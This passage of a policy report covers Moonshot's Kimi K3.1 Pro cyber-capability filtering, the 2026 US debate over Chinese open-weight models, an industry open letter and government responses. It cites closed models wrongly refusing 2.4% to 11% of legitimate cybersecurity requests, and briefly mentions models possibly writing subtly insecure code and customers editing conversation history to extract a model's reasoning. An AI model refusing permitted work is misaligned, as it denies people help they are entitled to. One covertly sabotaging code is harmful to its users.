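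Moonshot measured the effect of the filtering with a test in which the model finds and exploits software flaws in a controlled environment. K3.1 Pro scored 81%, compared with 90.5% for a version without the filtering and 33% for its predecessor, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. Filtering therefore reduced the gain over the predecessor from 57.5 points to 48, or by about a sixth.

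Moonshot's model may have kept the company's promise when compared with the best closed models, but it also gave everyone a far better hacking tool than Moonshot's previous open model. Closed models come with monitoring, so a free download that matches their ability still adds risk.

Hacking is probably harder to filter out than biology because it overlaps so much with ordinary programming. A model that can read a large program and find out why it crashes already has much of the skill needed to find a security flaw. Moonshot says it preserved the model's general coding ability, and K3.1 Pro still led open-weight models on Raschka's index in December. The model apparently lost little usefulness, perhaps because the cut was modest.

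Moonshot might also have had a legal motive. InternetUA adds that China had proposed export controls the week before that would ban exporting technology for generating malicious software with AI and restrict tools that find vulnerabilities automatically. A developer that publishes weights worldwide has good reason to avoid falling under such rules.

Moonshot also argues that open models help defenders, since more organizations can use them to check their own software. In Meta's tests, closed models wrongly refused between 2.4% and 11% of legitimate cybersecurity requests, which is some evidence that they hinder defenders. A security team can train an open model not to refuse such requests. But an attacker needs only one flaw, and after someone finds a flaw, a hospital or a small town may take months to install the fix.

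### The dispute of July 2026

American officials were already considering measures against Chinese AI companies before Kimi K3. In June 2026, a government panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, a trade blacklist, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026).

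K3's launch on July 16 made the question more urgent. Four days later, Axios reported that officials were looking for ways to make Chinese models harder for American companies to use. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) lists options that could discourage companies without an outright ban: regulatory pressure, limits on government purchasing and cybersecurity warnings.

The industry answered on July 24 with an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which Microsoft posted. It argues that open weights let startups and universities use advanced AI without training it, increase competition, and free customers from dependence on one provider. It admits that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace. It responds that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that relying on a few closed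 models creates points of failure that outsiders can't inspect. It asks the government to fund computing power and shared datasets, and to avoid "premature restrictions on open models".

The letter never mentions China. It defends open weights in general and presents them as a way for America to lead, though the proposals that prompted it concerned only Chinese models. This made it easier to sign for companies whose interests differed:

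| Signers | Examples | What they stood to gain |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmakers | Nvidia, AMD, Intel | More models that need their chips |
| Cloud companies and hosts | Amazon, Microsoft, Together AI, Fireworks AI | Freedom to keep selling models that others developed |
| Developers of open models | Meta, IBM, Mistral, Reflection | Freedom to release their own weights |
| Mainly closed developers | Google, OpenAI | Freedom to release smaller models alongside closed ones |
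| Companies that use open models | DoorDash, Uber, Spotify | Lower costs and a choice of suppliers |
| Security companies | CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks | Models they can adapt for defense |
| Investors | Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator | Cheaper ingredients for startups |

Meta's position is the least straightforward, because a rule against open weights would have hurt it, but a ban on Chinese models alone would have removed the two that Lambert ranks above its own. Nvidia's interest was clearer. Combs (2026) reports in *Nvidia, Microsoft and IBM among companies endorsing open-weight AI models* that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said open models strengthen cybersecurity and speed up innovation. Nvidia's interest soon grew, because in September it paid nearly $13 billion for Hugging Face, according to Gillin.

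Having a commercial interest doesn't make the signers wrong. Nonprofits such as Mozilla and EleutherAI signed too, and several of the arguments hold up. There is good evidence for the argument about competition, at least among hosts, and Arditi's study shows that outsiders do make discoveries by examining a model's internals. The weakest part is the claim that openness may be among the most important routes to safety. The letter supports it by comparing models with open-source software, but programmers who find a flaw in software can usually fix the faulty code and send out an update. Nobody can remove a dangerous ability from a model as precisely, or make people install the repaired version.

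### Anthropic and other critics

Anthropic did not sign the letter. Its main public complaint has been about distillation, and it had lobbied the government for help against it, according to Ars Technica. OpenAI had also lobbied for help, Ars Technica reported, but still signed. The letter calls distillation a widely used technique but says that targeted laws should deal with unlawful copying, which is compatible with OpenAI's complaint.

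When Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of copying its models in February 2026, it argued that copies don't keep the original's safeguards and that publishing their weights spreads dangerous abilities further. This is an argument about marginal risk, since a copy can give people what the closed original would have refused. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has been less concerned about openness itself. In a 2025 interview with the *Big Technology* podcast, he called it a red herring, because someone still has to host a large model, and said he cared about how good a competing model was. Anthropic also had a commercial interest, since its customers pay far more per token than users of Chinese open models and restrictions would have made it harder for them to switch.

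Other critics want conditions on release instead of a ban aimed at one country. *Beyond the binary*, from the European think tank CFG, proposes tiers that let a developer publish more as it shows that doing so is safe. The letter calls for nearly the opposite, protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". The two sides disagree about who should have to prove their case before a release. CFG's approach could block useful models, because a developer can't prove that a model will never cause harm. Under the letter's approach, protections would come only after harm, when people will already have copied the weights.

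*Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026) describes the heated debate in Silicon Valley after Moonshot let anyone in the world download K3 on July 27. A ban on American use would not have done much about misuse, because it would have stopped law-abiding companies from using the file but left it with hackers elsewhere. The case for a ban is better if the worry is that American companies will come to depend on Chinese developers, or that a model contains hidden flaws. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, argues that some risks remain even when a company runs a Chinese model on its own servers. Running it there prevents the model from sending data to China by default, but doesn't reveal whether the model writes subtly insecure code.

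### What the government has done since

The White House's framework of August 4 asked developers to submit the most capable closed American models for voluntary testing before release but exempted American open-weight models, according to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026). The Chinese state news agency relied on American press reports, which also said that open models might be reviewed later if their abilities jumped. Testing before release matters most for models that can't be recalled afterward, so the exemption makes sense only if American open models were still too weak at hacking to worry about.

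*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that, as of mid-October, the US government had not banned Chinese models or blacklisted any Chinese developer over distillation. Anthropic had meanwhile strengthened its own defenses against distillation, for example by preventing customers from editing a conversation's history to extract the model's reasoning. In September, Reuters found that a federal website was using a model from the Chinese company Alibaba to help people search proposed regulations.

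By November 20 the administration was considering a milder measure that would require companies such as Airbnb to state on their websites that they use Chinese models, according to AsiaOne. Three people told Reuters that the aim was to discourage their use without angering industry or Beijing, though it was unclear whether the idea had much support. Two House committee chairmen had also opened an investigation and written to Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of Cursor.

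A disclosure rule would preserve most of the benefits of open weights, but it would have to define what counts as a Chinese model. Cursor's maker built Composer 2 on a version of Kimi and then trained it further, and Thomson Reuters says it substantially retrained Qwen. A rule that covered every derivative would include many American open-weight models. If it exempted retrained models, a company could avoid the label with a little fine-tuning.
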